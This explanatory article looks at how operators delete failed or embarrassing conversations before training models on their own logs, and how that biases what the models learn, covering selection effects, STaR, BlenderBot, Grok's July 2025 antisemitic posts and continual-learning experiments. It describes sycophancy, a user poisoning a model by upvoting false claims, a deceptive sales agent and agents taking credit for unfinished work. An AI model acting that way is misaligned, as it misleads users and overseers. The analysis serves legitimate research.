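# How deleting embarrassing conversations affects AI models trained on their own deployment data

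## How models are trained on their own conversations, and what operators remove

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants store the models' conversations with users, and many train later versions of the model on them. The operator (the organization that runs a deployed model and controls its conversation logs) seldom uses all of them. Operators filter out personal data, illegal material and poor-quality text. They can also filter out conversations that embarrass them, such as those in which a user caught the model in a mistake or the model abused someone. Pruning means deleting conversations from the logs before training.

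People disagree about whether operators should remove a model's failed conversations from its training data. Some would remove them because a model comes to resemble the text it trains on. Others would keep them because a record of only successes overstates how often the model is right. A third option is to keep the failures and label them as failures. Choosing between these options requires knowing how conversations become training data and which ones operators remove.

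### From a chat to a weight update

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether 1900 was a leap year, and the chatbot says it was. The user objects that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, and the chatbot concedes the point.

The operator's servers log the exchange, and the operator then needs a signal of which answers were good. A user may have pressed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but more often the signal is what the user did next. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages retried an earlier request with some feedback added, and only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83% of messages. Many of these users were only clarifying what they wanted, so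 the figure doesn't measure the model's errors. Still, an operator that deleted every conversation with a dissatisfied user would lose much of its feedback. In a code editor, the signal can be a single keystroke. The company Cursor trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept and which they reject, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

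The operator then filters the conversations, which may remove the leap-year exchange. It trains the model on the rest by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The operator then tests the new version, releases it, and begins logging new conversations.

The effect of deleting a conversation depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses by raising the probability of each response given its prompt. The model learns only from the examples the operator kept. Deleting the leap-year exchange removes one example of conceding and gives the remaining examples more weight, but training does not penalize conceding.

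Reinforcement learning makes rewarded responses more likely and penalised ones less likely, so a model can also learn from a bad answer. For example, the operator can give a low score to the claim that 1900 was a leap year and a high score to the correction. A failed response that is kept in training and marked as something to avoid is called a negative example. If the operator prunes the failure, there is nothing left to penalise, and reinforcement learning on the remaining logs teaches the model no more about leap years than imitation would.

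### Two attempts, six years apart

Researchers at Facebook built an early version of this loop, the self-feeding chatbot, described in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019). The bot made small talk with paid volunteers while a second model estimated from their replies whether they were satisfied. When they seemed satisfied, the human's reply, never the bot's own, became a new example for the bot to imitate. When they seemed dissatisfied, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said, and the answer became a different kind of training example. The researchers periodically retrained the bot on everything collected.

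Researchers measured how often a chatbot picked the right reply out of 20 candidates. Trained on 20,000 examples of humans talking to humans, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 examples from conversations that were going well raised this to 35.4%. Adding 60,000 pieces of feedback from conversations that were going badly instead raised it to 37.8%, and adding both raised it to 39.7%. When the bot started with 131,000 human examples, adding both gained only 1.6 points. The bot was tiny by present standards and chose from stock replies, so these results are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The design is more instructive, because each feedback example left out the bot's poor answer but kept the human's correction, whereas an operator who deletes the whole conversation loses both.

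Jin and colleagues, from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, applied the idea to a modern language model. They call their method Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, and it has two forms. In the first, whenever a user gave feedback, the model rewrote its earlier answer accordingly, and training favoured the rewrite over the original. The training objective rewards the model for raising the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one, with both changes measured against a frozen copy of its earlier self. The second form is for requests that drew no feedback. The model wrote 64 candidate answers, a separate scoring model ranked them against a summary of that user's tastes, and the best and worst became the preferred and rejected answers.

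The first form raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, using simulated users who pointed to a faulty step in a solution without correcting it. The second raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, from 20.9% to 77.9%. Most of that gain did not depend on knowing the user, since the win rate reached 77.0% with a scoring model that ignored individual tastes. Both forms beat supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, which Jin and colleagues attribute to imitation having "only positive examples".

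Without a quality filter, Jin and colleagues' rewriting method gained 2.5 points on their user-based test and 3.3 on standard ones. With the filter, it gained 23.4 and 17.7. This is strong evidence that raw conversation logs need cleaning, but it doesn't support deleting failures, because the filter removed bad rewrites and poor-quality data while the unsatisfactory original answer stayed in as the rejected half of each pair. The model also wasn't exactly learning from its own deployment. Real users had written the messages to ChatGPT, and Jin and colleagues had a small Llama model regenerate the replies and trained on a fixed dataset.

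### Which products learn from their users

Large chatbots do not learn while someone is talking to them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, in which the weights stay fixed until the developer ships an update. Telling a model that it did well does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. When a chatbot recalls a user's name from last week, it is looking the name up in a store separate from the weights.

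Between releases, though, user conversations are used for training. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations with it unless they opt out. Anthropic has had a similar opt-out policy for its Claude chatbot since September 2025, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

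Developers publish summaries of their training data under EU law. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that it did not train the model on interactions with that model, but did train it on interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. Earlier models probably produced those conversations. If so, GPT-6 Astra learned from its predecessors' successes and failures. Some of its training data dates from as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before release.

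The training of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company SpacexAI (formerly xAI), is closer to a loop. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) answers "yes" to both questions and adds that the company refines the model continuously on new data. The company, still called xAI in July, gave 14 July 2026 as Grok 4.5's EU release date. Grok 4.6, which it trained further from the same weights, followed on 12 August.

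Some commercial models are already trained continually, meaning that their weights are repeatedly updated after deployment on data from their own use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor retrains its coding model on user responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours, the fastest published cycle. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, classes changes to the weights after deployment as "under research", which fits systems that update while running better than it fits Cursor's rapid releases.

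Operators disclose much less about what they filter out. OpenAI and SpacexAI both say they filter for quality and safety, remove illegal content and reduce personal information. Neither summary includes a rule for conversations in which the model lost an argument, and "safety" could cover a model's offensive output or only dangerous material from the web. Operators also don't always discard bad conversations. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* has listed conversations flagged for violating the company's usage policy among its training sources.

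### Four things an operator may delete

A deletion rule is the written or informal criterion operators use to decide which conversations to delete. "Remove anything where the model looks bad" is a poor deletion rule because it covers at least four different things.

| What the operator deletes | Who was right | Probable effect on a model that imitates the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A conceded argument: the model was wrong and admitted it | The user | Less ready to admit error |
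| A wrong answer stubbornly defended | The user | Readier to admit error |
| A cave-in: the model was right, then accepted a false claim | The model, at first | Less ready to give way |
| Offensive or harmful conduct | Often beside the point | Less such conduct, but also fewer apologies for it |

These deletions can have opposite effects. Removing the leap-year concession takes away an example of good behaviour under correction, but if the chatbot had kept insisting that 1900 was a leap year, the same deletion would have removed an example of bad behaviour. An operator who deletes "lost arguments" may remove both kinds of example, and the net effect depends on the proportion of each.

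Justified concessions are also hard to tell apart from cases where the chatbot gives in to a user who is wrong. Suppose another user wrongly claims that 2000 was not a leap year, and the chatbot backs down. The transcript ends much as the first one did, with the chatbot thanking the user and withdrawing its answer. A filter that searches for such phrases will catch both transcripts, and could separate them only by checking who was right.

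Suppose a model has 100 factual disputes with users. The user is right in 60 of them, and the model concedes in 40 and refuses to concede in 20. The user is wrong in the other 40, and the model wrongly concedes in 10 and keeps its position in 30. The operator then deletes 90% of the conversations in which the model conceded, so their keep-probability, the chance that a conversation of a given kind survives pruning, is 0.1. Only 4 of the 40 correct concessions remain, along with all 20 refusals to concede, so the share of the model's errors that it admits falls from two-thirds in the original logs to a sixth in the pruned logs. The rate of wrong concessions also falls, from a quarter of the disputes in which the model was right to about 3%. Statisticians call this a selection effect, an error that arises when data are chosen by a process related to the outcome being studied. Experiments are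 needed to determine how closely a trained model follows such shifts in its data.

One of the three model properties examined in those experiments is calibration, the agreement between the confidence a model assigns to its answers and how often they are right. A model that assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers is well calibrated if 90 are correct and overconfident if only 70 are. Hancock and colleagues warned that a model that performs badly will also be bad at detecting when it is doing so, which matters if the model helps choose its own training data.

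Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy, as when the chatbot gave up its correct answer about the year 2000. Training on user satisfaction could encourage it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses some requests. Its users protest, usually with good reason, and training the assistant on what satisfies them teaches it to agree to all users' requests more often.

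Entrenchment occurs when a model's view grows stronger over training rounds without new evidence for it. Say a model recommends one of two equally good programming languages 60% of the time, and its operator deletes the conversations in which users talked it out of that choice. If the next version recommends the language 70% of the time and the one after that 80%, the view has become entrenched. Hancock and colleagues noted in 2019 the general danger that a model trained on its own output may reinforce its existing faults.

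### Grok's posts of July 2025

The best-documented case of an operator removing its model's output concerns Grok, which answers users publicly on Elon Musk's social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Adolf Hitler. Reuters, in *Musk's AI firm deletes posts praising Hitler from Grok chatbot* (2025), reported that the company deleted the posts after complaints from X users and the Anti-Defamation League. Musk said, as quoted by PolitiFact, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please", so the episode involved both offensive conduct and something like sycophancy.

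The posts disappeared from X, but there is no public evidence that xAI also removed them from its training data. In an explanation reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI blamed instructions that told Grok not to fear giving offence and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI removed the outdated code that had brought those instructions back and reworked the system around it, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Neither step involves retraining. The closest hint about data is Musk's complaint on 12 July of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*. He was referring to the material that goes into the underlying model and did not mention the deleted posts.

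Deleting the posts did not remove what people had written about them. Within days, xAI's next model, Grok 4, showed a new fault, which Willison also recorded. When asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found jokes about Grok having called itself "MechaHitler", and gave that as its answer. xAI changed the instructions again. Any later training set drawn from the web or X could contain the same jokes, along with news reports and other users' quotations of the posts.

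SpacexAI's 2026 summary confirms that the company trained Grok 4.5 on X posts and conversations with Grok, after filtering them for quality and safety. It does not mention the July 2025 posts. The company is also fighting a California law that requires developers to publish documentation about their training data. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, gave late 2026 as the date for the appeal ruling.

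## The case for removing failures

People who favor deleting a model's failures point out that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model its bad responses as readily as its good ones. If an operator trains the chatbot on all its turns in the leap-year exchange, the chatbot becomes more likely to concede when corrected, but also more likely to say that 1900 was a leap year. The user's correction comes only after that claim, so the chatbot learns the claim as an answer to the question alone. They also worry about conduct, because researchers have found that even training on accounts of AI misbehavior can affect how a model behaves.

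### Training on verified successes

An established training method supports this view. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning before answering questions with known answers. They discarded the reasoning that ended in a wrong answer and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. Then they repeated the cycle with the improved model. In effect, each attempt had a keep-probability of 1 if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

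The method brought GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, close to the 73.0% scored by a model 30 times larger that was trained to give answers directly. But the basic loop stalled because the model got no training signal from the questions it failed. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by showing the model the correct answer to each failed question, asking for reasoning that led to it, and training on that reasoning as if the model had found it unaided. They still discarded the failed reasoning, but they needed a record of which questions the model had failed.

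In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model makes many attempts, a checker rejects the ones that fail, and the same model or another one trains on the rest. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard way to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor. *Marathoner* (2026) kept 40,820 of a stronger model's coding runs, each of which had passed every automated test, and trained a smaller model on them. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) filtered reasoning written by an earlier stage of its own model, then retrained the model on about a million examples.

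*daVinci-Agency* (2026) isolates the effect of the filter by training GLM-4.6, a large Chinese model, on its own attempts at 1,181 programming tasks. Without a filter, the model's average score on five benchmarks fell from 0.405 to 0.205, and its score on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, fell from 0.608 to 0.090. With the same number of filtered attempts, the average rose to 0.421. The unfiltered run closely resembles an operator training a model on raw logs, except that the model was writing code rather than talking to users. The filter mostly prevented damage, since the gain over the original model was small and came mostly from one test of scientific programming.

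The effect was much smaller when Slinko and colleagues trained a model on another model's runs. A model trained on 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs fixed 28.5% of the bugs in its test, while one trained on only the successes fixed 30.9%. The failed runs also helped, since training on them alone raised the share of bugs fixed from 7.0% to about 28.5%. Most steps in a failed run are sound, and keeping the failed runs but skipping the steps that a critic model had marked as harmful worked better than removing them, with 32.2% of bugs fixed.

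Agents that store past runs in a searchable memory, without changing their weights, show a similar pattern. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that mistakes in the stored runs spread to later tasks. An agent with strict rules about what to store started slowly, but after roughly 2,000 tasks it overtook even an agent with an error-free memory.

Training a model on verified successes can make it lose abilities even as its average score rises. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) put an 8-billion-parameter model through three rounds of STaR-style training and tested it on 1,163 mathematics problems near the limit of its ability. Its accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but it could no longer reliably solve 106 problems that it had solved before. An untrained copy given the same tests appeared to lose about 8 by chance alone. The researchers chose borderline problems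 to make such losses visible, so the rate would be lower on ordinary ones.

### Users who set out to corrupt the model

Some users also try to make a deployed model misbehave, and an operator who trains on every conversation lets them influence what the model learns. The fullest published account of this problem concerns BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) describe in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* how they used its conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. The models are old, but few companies have published this much about learning from real users.

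The researchers first sorted the conversations with a classifier that flags offensive messages. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which put about 60,000 of some 227,000 conversations in that group. Paid raters judged 75% of the human messages in ordinary conversations to be good, but only 45% of those in adversarial ones. The bot also gave inappropriate replies more often in adversarial conversations, at 2.4% compared with 0.6% in ordinary ones.

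Judging messages one at a time misses much hostile behaviour, because the users responsible tend to repeat it. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* by training a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Half of its simulated teachers were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

| What the researchers removed before training | Classifier's error rate |
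|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% |
| Suspicious examples, judged one by one | 19% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious examples from the rest | 12% |
| Every wrong label, using perfect knowledge | 8% |

The user-level filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28% against one kind of troll, who sent only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe.

For BlenderBot 3x, Meta's researchers trained a second model to predict whether people would call a reply good, and used it to label the bot's past replies. They discarded any reply labelled good that came from a conversation with a user who had sent unsafe messages. Raters judged 94.4% of the new bot's replies to be good after three rounds of training, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

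That rise can't be attributed to deletion alone, because the training also penalised replies labelled bad. Experiments on a smaller version of the bot separated the two effects. The bot scored 84.2% when trained to imitate all its past replies and 90.3% when trained to imitate only the accepted ones. But these scores came from the same model that had selected which replies to keep, so the test favoured the filter. Deletion made almost no difference to a second measure, the overlap between the bot's replies and ones written by experts (16.63 against 16.64).

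The filtered training didn't make the small bot safer either. In the most hostile conversations, 60% of its replies were safe, slightly fewer than before. When the researchers instead kept the hostile messages in training and replaced the bot's offensive replies with polite refusals, the figure rose to over 99%. They also had to train the bot not to use those refusals in harmless conversations.

Hostile users can also corrupt a model through feedback. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user with no special access could implant false claims in a model, affecting all its users. The user prompted the model until it happened to produce the claim, then upvoted that answer. Removing conversations that users disliked would not stop this attack, because the attacker upvotes the poisoned answer.

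### Losing the choice of training environment

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives a more general argument for filtering. Before release, developers choose a model's training environments, meaning the simulated tasks it practises on and what those tasks reward. They can remove or change an environment that rewards bad conduct, and they can add training meant to preserve the model's character. A model that keeps learning after release trains on whatever jobs its users give it, and nobody selected those jobs with the model's values in mind.

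The essay compares this to how work changes people. Someone paid by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time, and someone who negotiates for a living may get better at manipulating others. It also cites a research project that trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. Pruning lets developers regain some control, because even if they can't choose which jobs the model does, they can choose which ones it learns from.

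This argument supports deleting misconduct, which often isn't the same as failure. A sales agent that misleads a customer and closes the deal has succeeded at its task, so a filter that removes unsuccessful runs would leave the deception in the training data. Continual learning can also make harmful examples harder to spot. Developers can inspect a fixed dataset as a whole before they train on it, but, as the essay points out, an attacker can feed a continually learning model harmful examples one at a time.

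### Privacy and the law

An operator may have privacy or legal reasons to delete a conversation, regardless of how the model performed. People type medical histories, passwords and other people's secrets into chatbots, and a model trained on those chats may repeat them to strangers. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of leading developers' privacy policies, predicts that most users won't opt out of such training unless a company clearly prompts them to or makes it easy. EU data protection law also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. Some material is illegal even to possess, so an operator can't keep it even with a warning label.

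These deletions have to come before training, because erasing a conversation afterward does not change the weights of a model that has learned from it. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, describes Grok's training on user data as irreversible for that reason. Conversations can also stay on a company's servers long after users wanted them gone. In May 2025, a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats even if users had deleted them. *Position* also reports that companies kept feedback data for three to ten years, whether or not the user had closed the account.

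An operator can usually protect a user's privacy without deleting the model's mistake. Meta's researchers let BlenderBot users withhold individual conversations and removed identifying details from the rest. If the user in the leap-year exchange had mentioned a home address, the operator could remove it and keep the rest of the conversation.

### Nightly training for up to a year

Most of this evidence covers one or a few rounds of training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) comes closest to testing an operator's situation over a long period. Kongsilp used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks for a simulated user. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and overnight the model trained on those and on recent lessons from earlier nights.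 The judge's criterion therefore worked as a deletion rule. Kongsilp did 127 runs of this daily cycle, each lasting between six days and a year.

Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that matches a request. The model was tested regularly on tasks outside the training set and scored on a scale from 0 to 100, starting at about 13. Kongsilp compared five kinds of judge.

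| Judge | What it went by | Mean score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Whether the purchase matched the request | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The user's praise or complaint, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model, told the user's reaction | Its own steps and purchase, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
| A separate model that reads reactions | The request and the user's next move and words | 39.7 (in a second experiment) |
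| No training | Nothing | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves improved at first, reaching averages of 55 and 45 after a week, and then declined. Five runs in which the model judged itself and could see the user's words continued for a year. They ended at an average of 5, while a run judged by the true outcome ended at 61. Under every judge except the true outcome, the model also got a second try at failed purchases and extra training on the results, which may explain part of the gap. The models learned little beyond finishing a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out, and the ones that collapsed had stopped buying.

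The worst collapses happened when polite users' failed conversations were mistaken for successes. When Kongsilp made the simulated users react more like real people, some gave up with warm thanks, and the second version of the reaction-reading model classified this as success. Three of its five runs trained on such exchanges on the first night, fell to scores of 3 or below the next day and never recovered. A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, down from 15.8%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14.

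Kongsilp then pooled the 97 two-week runs in which the model had learned anything. The larger the share of failures among a model's lessons, the lower its final score, with a Spearman correlation of -0.81 (this compares rankings, and -1 would mean exactly reversed orders). Kongsilp notes that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, since all the models began at about the same level. Of 20 runs judged by the reaction-reading model, seven included a failure in the first night's lessons, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Among the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and that model had never learned anything.

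In another set of runs, the models worked in customer service, changing bookings and orders in a database that the customer couldn't see. Customers often thanked the agent for work it hadn't done. One asked it to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it warmly, although it hadn't completed the task. The reaction-reading model correctly interpreted such customers as satisfied, so 80% of the lessons it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

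In customer service, the larger model's score fell from 23% to 13%, even though a perfect judge ensured that it trained only on true successes. About three-quarters of its training examples came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Because there were only three runs per condition and the exams were small, Kongsilp treats this as an observation that unbalanced training data may narrow a model's abilities. The same could plausibly happen in larger systems, because deleting failures removes the most examples from the subjects a model finds hardest.

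There could also be too few clean lessons. The four successful runs with the third version of the reaction reader took in about two lessons a day, at most a tenth of which were failures, compared with 20 a day for the true-outcome judge. Their scores still fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 9–22 on day 60, no better than self-judging. Kongsilp doesn't know why, since other models had held their gains for two weeks on even fewer lessons. To test whether scarcity was the cause, Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day. An operator with millions of conversations has less reason to worry about a shortage overall, but could still have too few lessons in a rare language or an obscure subject.

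### What the judge has to detect

The strongest results for deletion come from tasks with an outside check on whether the model succeeded, such as a known answer or software tests. Weaker checks give less dependable results. Xu, Yan and colleagues compared keeping solutions that reached the correct answer with keeping those that agreed with the model's majority vote. In three runs of each method, keeping correct solutions always raised accuracy, by 5.6 to 6.9 points. Using the majority vote raised it once, by 4.0 points, and lowered it twice.

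In ordinary conversation, the operator often has only the user's reaction to go on, which is a poor guide to failure. When BlenderBot users marked a reply as inappropriate, independent raters still called it good 46% of the time. Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only if the user could check the result, and not learning from unclear reactions. According to one theorem about idealised models, repeated retraining on curated output moves a model towards whatever the curator prefers, so a mistaken criterion does more harm the longer the retraining continues.

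The case for removal therefore depends on a judge that removes conversations because the model failed in them, and embarrassment is a poor substitute for that judgment. The conversation with the customer whose flights stayed booked was friendly, and no press officer would want to delete it, but it was one of the examples that taught the model to fail. The user whose chatbot wrongly agreed that 2000 was not a leap year was also satisfied. A sound judge would reject both conversations. In the exchange about 1900, it would reject the false claim but not the concession that followed.

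## The case that removal biases what the model learns

Removing conversations changes the proportions of the data even if the judge selecting them never makes a mistake. If an operator removes conversations because the model was wrong in them, the model's error rate in the remaining logs will be lower than its true rate. Critics of pruning argue that a model trained on those logs will misjudge how reliable it is and how arguments with users tend to end. Their argument is based on statistical ideas much older than language models, which can also be used to distinguish deletions that cause this problem from those that don't.

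### Deleting by prompt and deleting by outcome

Let x be a prompt, meaning everything in the conversation before the model replies. Let y be the outcome, such as the reply itself or whether it was right. In the full logs, each pair of x and y occurs with probability p(x, y), and the operator keeps it with probability s(x, y), the keep-probability. The distribution of the pairs that survive is proportional to

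p(x, y) × s(x, y)

A model that imitates the logs learns how likely each outcome is for a given prompt, written p(y | x). After pruning, it learns a different quantity:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) × s(x, y) ÷ (the sum of p(y′ | x) × s(x, y′) over all possible outcomes y′)

If the keep-probability s depends only on the prompt, it has the same value in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels and q(y | x) equals p(y | x). For example, an operator who deletes half of all conversations about medicine, regardless of how they went, has fewer medical examples but the same proportion of right and wrong answers among them. An operator who deletes all of them leaves the model to generalise from other subjects. If the keep-probability also depends on the outcome, it doesn't cancel, and the outcomes the operator prefers to keep become too common.

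*How to be fair?* (2024), a paper on biased training data, proves that when there are only two outcomes, the odds of one against the other after selection equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of their probabilities of being kept. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) applies the general point to language models. A model trained on selected data learns how likely an outcome is given both the prompt and the fact that someone selected the example.

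A rule such as "remove conversations with angry users" deletes bad answers more often than good ones, because the anger usually comes after the model's answer and is partly caused by it. Operators can easily mistake this deletion by outcome for deletion by prompt, since the rule seems to be about users. A rule based only on the user's first message avoids this problem. Many privacy deletions also cause little of this bias, because people reveal their home addresses both in conversations that go well and in ones that go badly.

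### Rubin and Heckman on missing data

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin asked when an analyst can safely ignore why some data are missing. One condition is that the data are "missing at random", which means that the chance that a value is missing may depend on things the analyst can observe, but not on the missing value itself.

Suppose older people often skip a survey's question about income. If the survey also records age, and people of the same age are equally likely to skip the question whatever they earn, the incomes are "missing at random". In an easier case, which the textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* calls "missing completely at random", every value has the same chance of being missing. But if people skip the question because they earn a lot, statisticians now call the incomes "missing not at random". Lost arguments that an operator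 has deleted are also missing not at random, because the operator deleted them for how they ended.

In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977), the economist James Heckman studied a similar problem with women's wages. Economists could observe wages only for women who had jobs, and those women had taken jobs partly because of what they could earn. Heckman used two equations, one that predicts a woman's wage from her measured characteristics and another that predicts whether she works. Each equation has its own remainder for everything unmeasured.

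If the two remainders are unrelated, studying only working women makes the result somewhat less precise but doesn't bias it. If they are related, the average wage remainder among working women is no longer zero, and it varies with whatever affects their decision to work. An analyst who doesn't account for that average will attribute its effect to something else. For example, the number of children a woman has may appear to affect her wage when it affects only whether she takes a job.

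The same false pattern could appear in a chatbot's logs. Suppose a model is right in 60% of its disputes with users, in both English and Portuguese, and the operator's filter finds the disputes it lost by searching for English apologies. If the filter removes 80% of the lost disputes in English and none in Portuguese, the model will be right in 88% of the remaining English disputes and 60% of the Portuguese ones. A model trained on these logs would learn a difference between the languages that doesn't exist.

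Heckman also pointed out that analysts can cause the bias themselves, for instance by studying only families that stayed together throughout a survey. But the bias isn't always large. In Heckman's own data on American women, selection affected estimates of how much they worked, but there was little evidence that it affected estimates of their hourly wages. So developers can use the theory to identify a risky deletion rule, but they still have to measure how much damage the rule does.

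Heckman also distinguishes between censored samples, where the analyst can estimate from the data how likely each case was to be included, and truncated samples, where this is impossible. An operator who deletes conversations and keeps no record has a truncated sample. If the operator records how many of each kind it deleted, the sample is close to a censored one, and the operator could later correct for the deletions by giving the surviving failures more weight.

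### A thousand disputes

Suppose users challenge a model's answers 1,000 times, and the model is right 600 times and wrong 400 times. Before retraining, the operator deletes 80% of the disputes in which the model was wrong, leaving 80 of them. The model was right in 600 of the 680 remaining disputes, or 88%. If a model learned from these logs how often it is right when challenged, it would learn 88% instead of 60%.

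The odds rule gives the same answer. The true odds that the model is right are 600 to 400, or 1.5. The operator keeps all the disputes the model won and a fifth of those it lost, so the ratio of keep-probabilities is 5. Multiplying the two gives odds of 7.5 to 1, or a probability of 88%. If the operator had deleted 80% of all disputes at random, 120 wins and 80 losses would remain, and the rate would still be 60%. A careless filter that removed 30% of the wins along with 80% of the losses would leave 420 wins and 80 losses, or 84%.

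The size of the error depends on how good the model was to begin with.

| How often the model is really right | How often it is right in the logs after the operator deletes 80% of its errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36% |
| 31% | 69% |
| 60% | 88% |
| 90% | 98% |
| 99% | 99.8% |

The gap is largest, at 38 percentage points, when the model is right about 31% of the time, so the logs are most misleading about subjects the model handles badly. If the model makes one error in 100, deletion barely changes its success rate in the logs but cuts its error rate there almost fivefold, to about one in 500.

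A language model trained by imitation learns how often replies to an objection defend the original answer or concede, and how certain they sound, rather than calculating a success rate. It may also learn to recognise the kinds of dispute it tends to lose, which would make the overall rate less important. But the bias would remain, because the deletion rule multiplies the odds of success in the remaining data by five within each kind of dispute.

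### When the shift is the purpose

Supporters of removal can reply that they want this shift, and that methods such as STaR improve models in this way. If a chatbot gives the right answer about leap years 60% of the time, training it on logs in which 88% of the answers are right should improve it. And if the retrained model did win 88% of its disputes, there would be nothing wrong with it learning that figure.

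The bias does harm when removal improves the logs more than training on them improves the model. In the daVinci-Agency experiment, training on filtered attempts raised the model's average score only slightly. A model can often learn the right answer to a question it has seen before, but it may be wrong as often as ever on the questions it will face that the logs never covered.

The mathematics of training shows what pruning rewards. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that a model trained on exact, unfiltered samples of its own output has an expected gradient of zero. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the weights, so on average such training changes nothing. Deleting by prompt preserves this result. When the keep-probability depends on the outcome, the same algebra gives

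the average of s(x, y) × ∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ (the average of s(x, y))

Here ∇ means the gradient, and the averages are over the model's own replies. The right-hand side is the change that would most quickly raise the share of replies that survive deletion. Reinforcement learning would make the same update if the reward for each reply were its chance of being kept. A deletion rule therefore acts as a reward, even if the operator doesn't intend it as one. If the rule removes conversations in which the model admits a mistake, training makes admissions rarer, because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so making other replies more likely makes admissions less likely.

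Training departs from this ideal even when nobody deletes anything. Sumit and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer 3,000 trivia questions and then trained it on its answers, for five rounds. They trained on each answer twice and used a common setting that stops the model from choosing very unlikely words. The variety of the model's answers, measured as entropy, fell by 60% between the first set of answers and the fifth. In a single run with neither feature, entropy stayed flat. Repetition caused most of the narrowing, but the setting also contributed, and excluding unlikely words is itself a mild form of selection by outcome.

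### The antidepressant trials

Medical researchers have measured what happens when failures go missing from a record. American drug companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application, and report the results by methods they chose in advance. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what medical journals had published about them.

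| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

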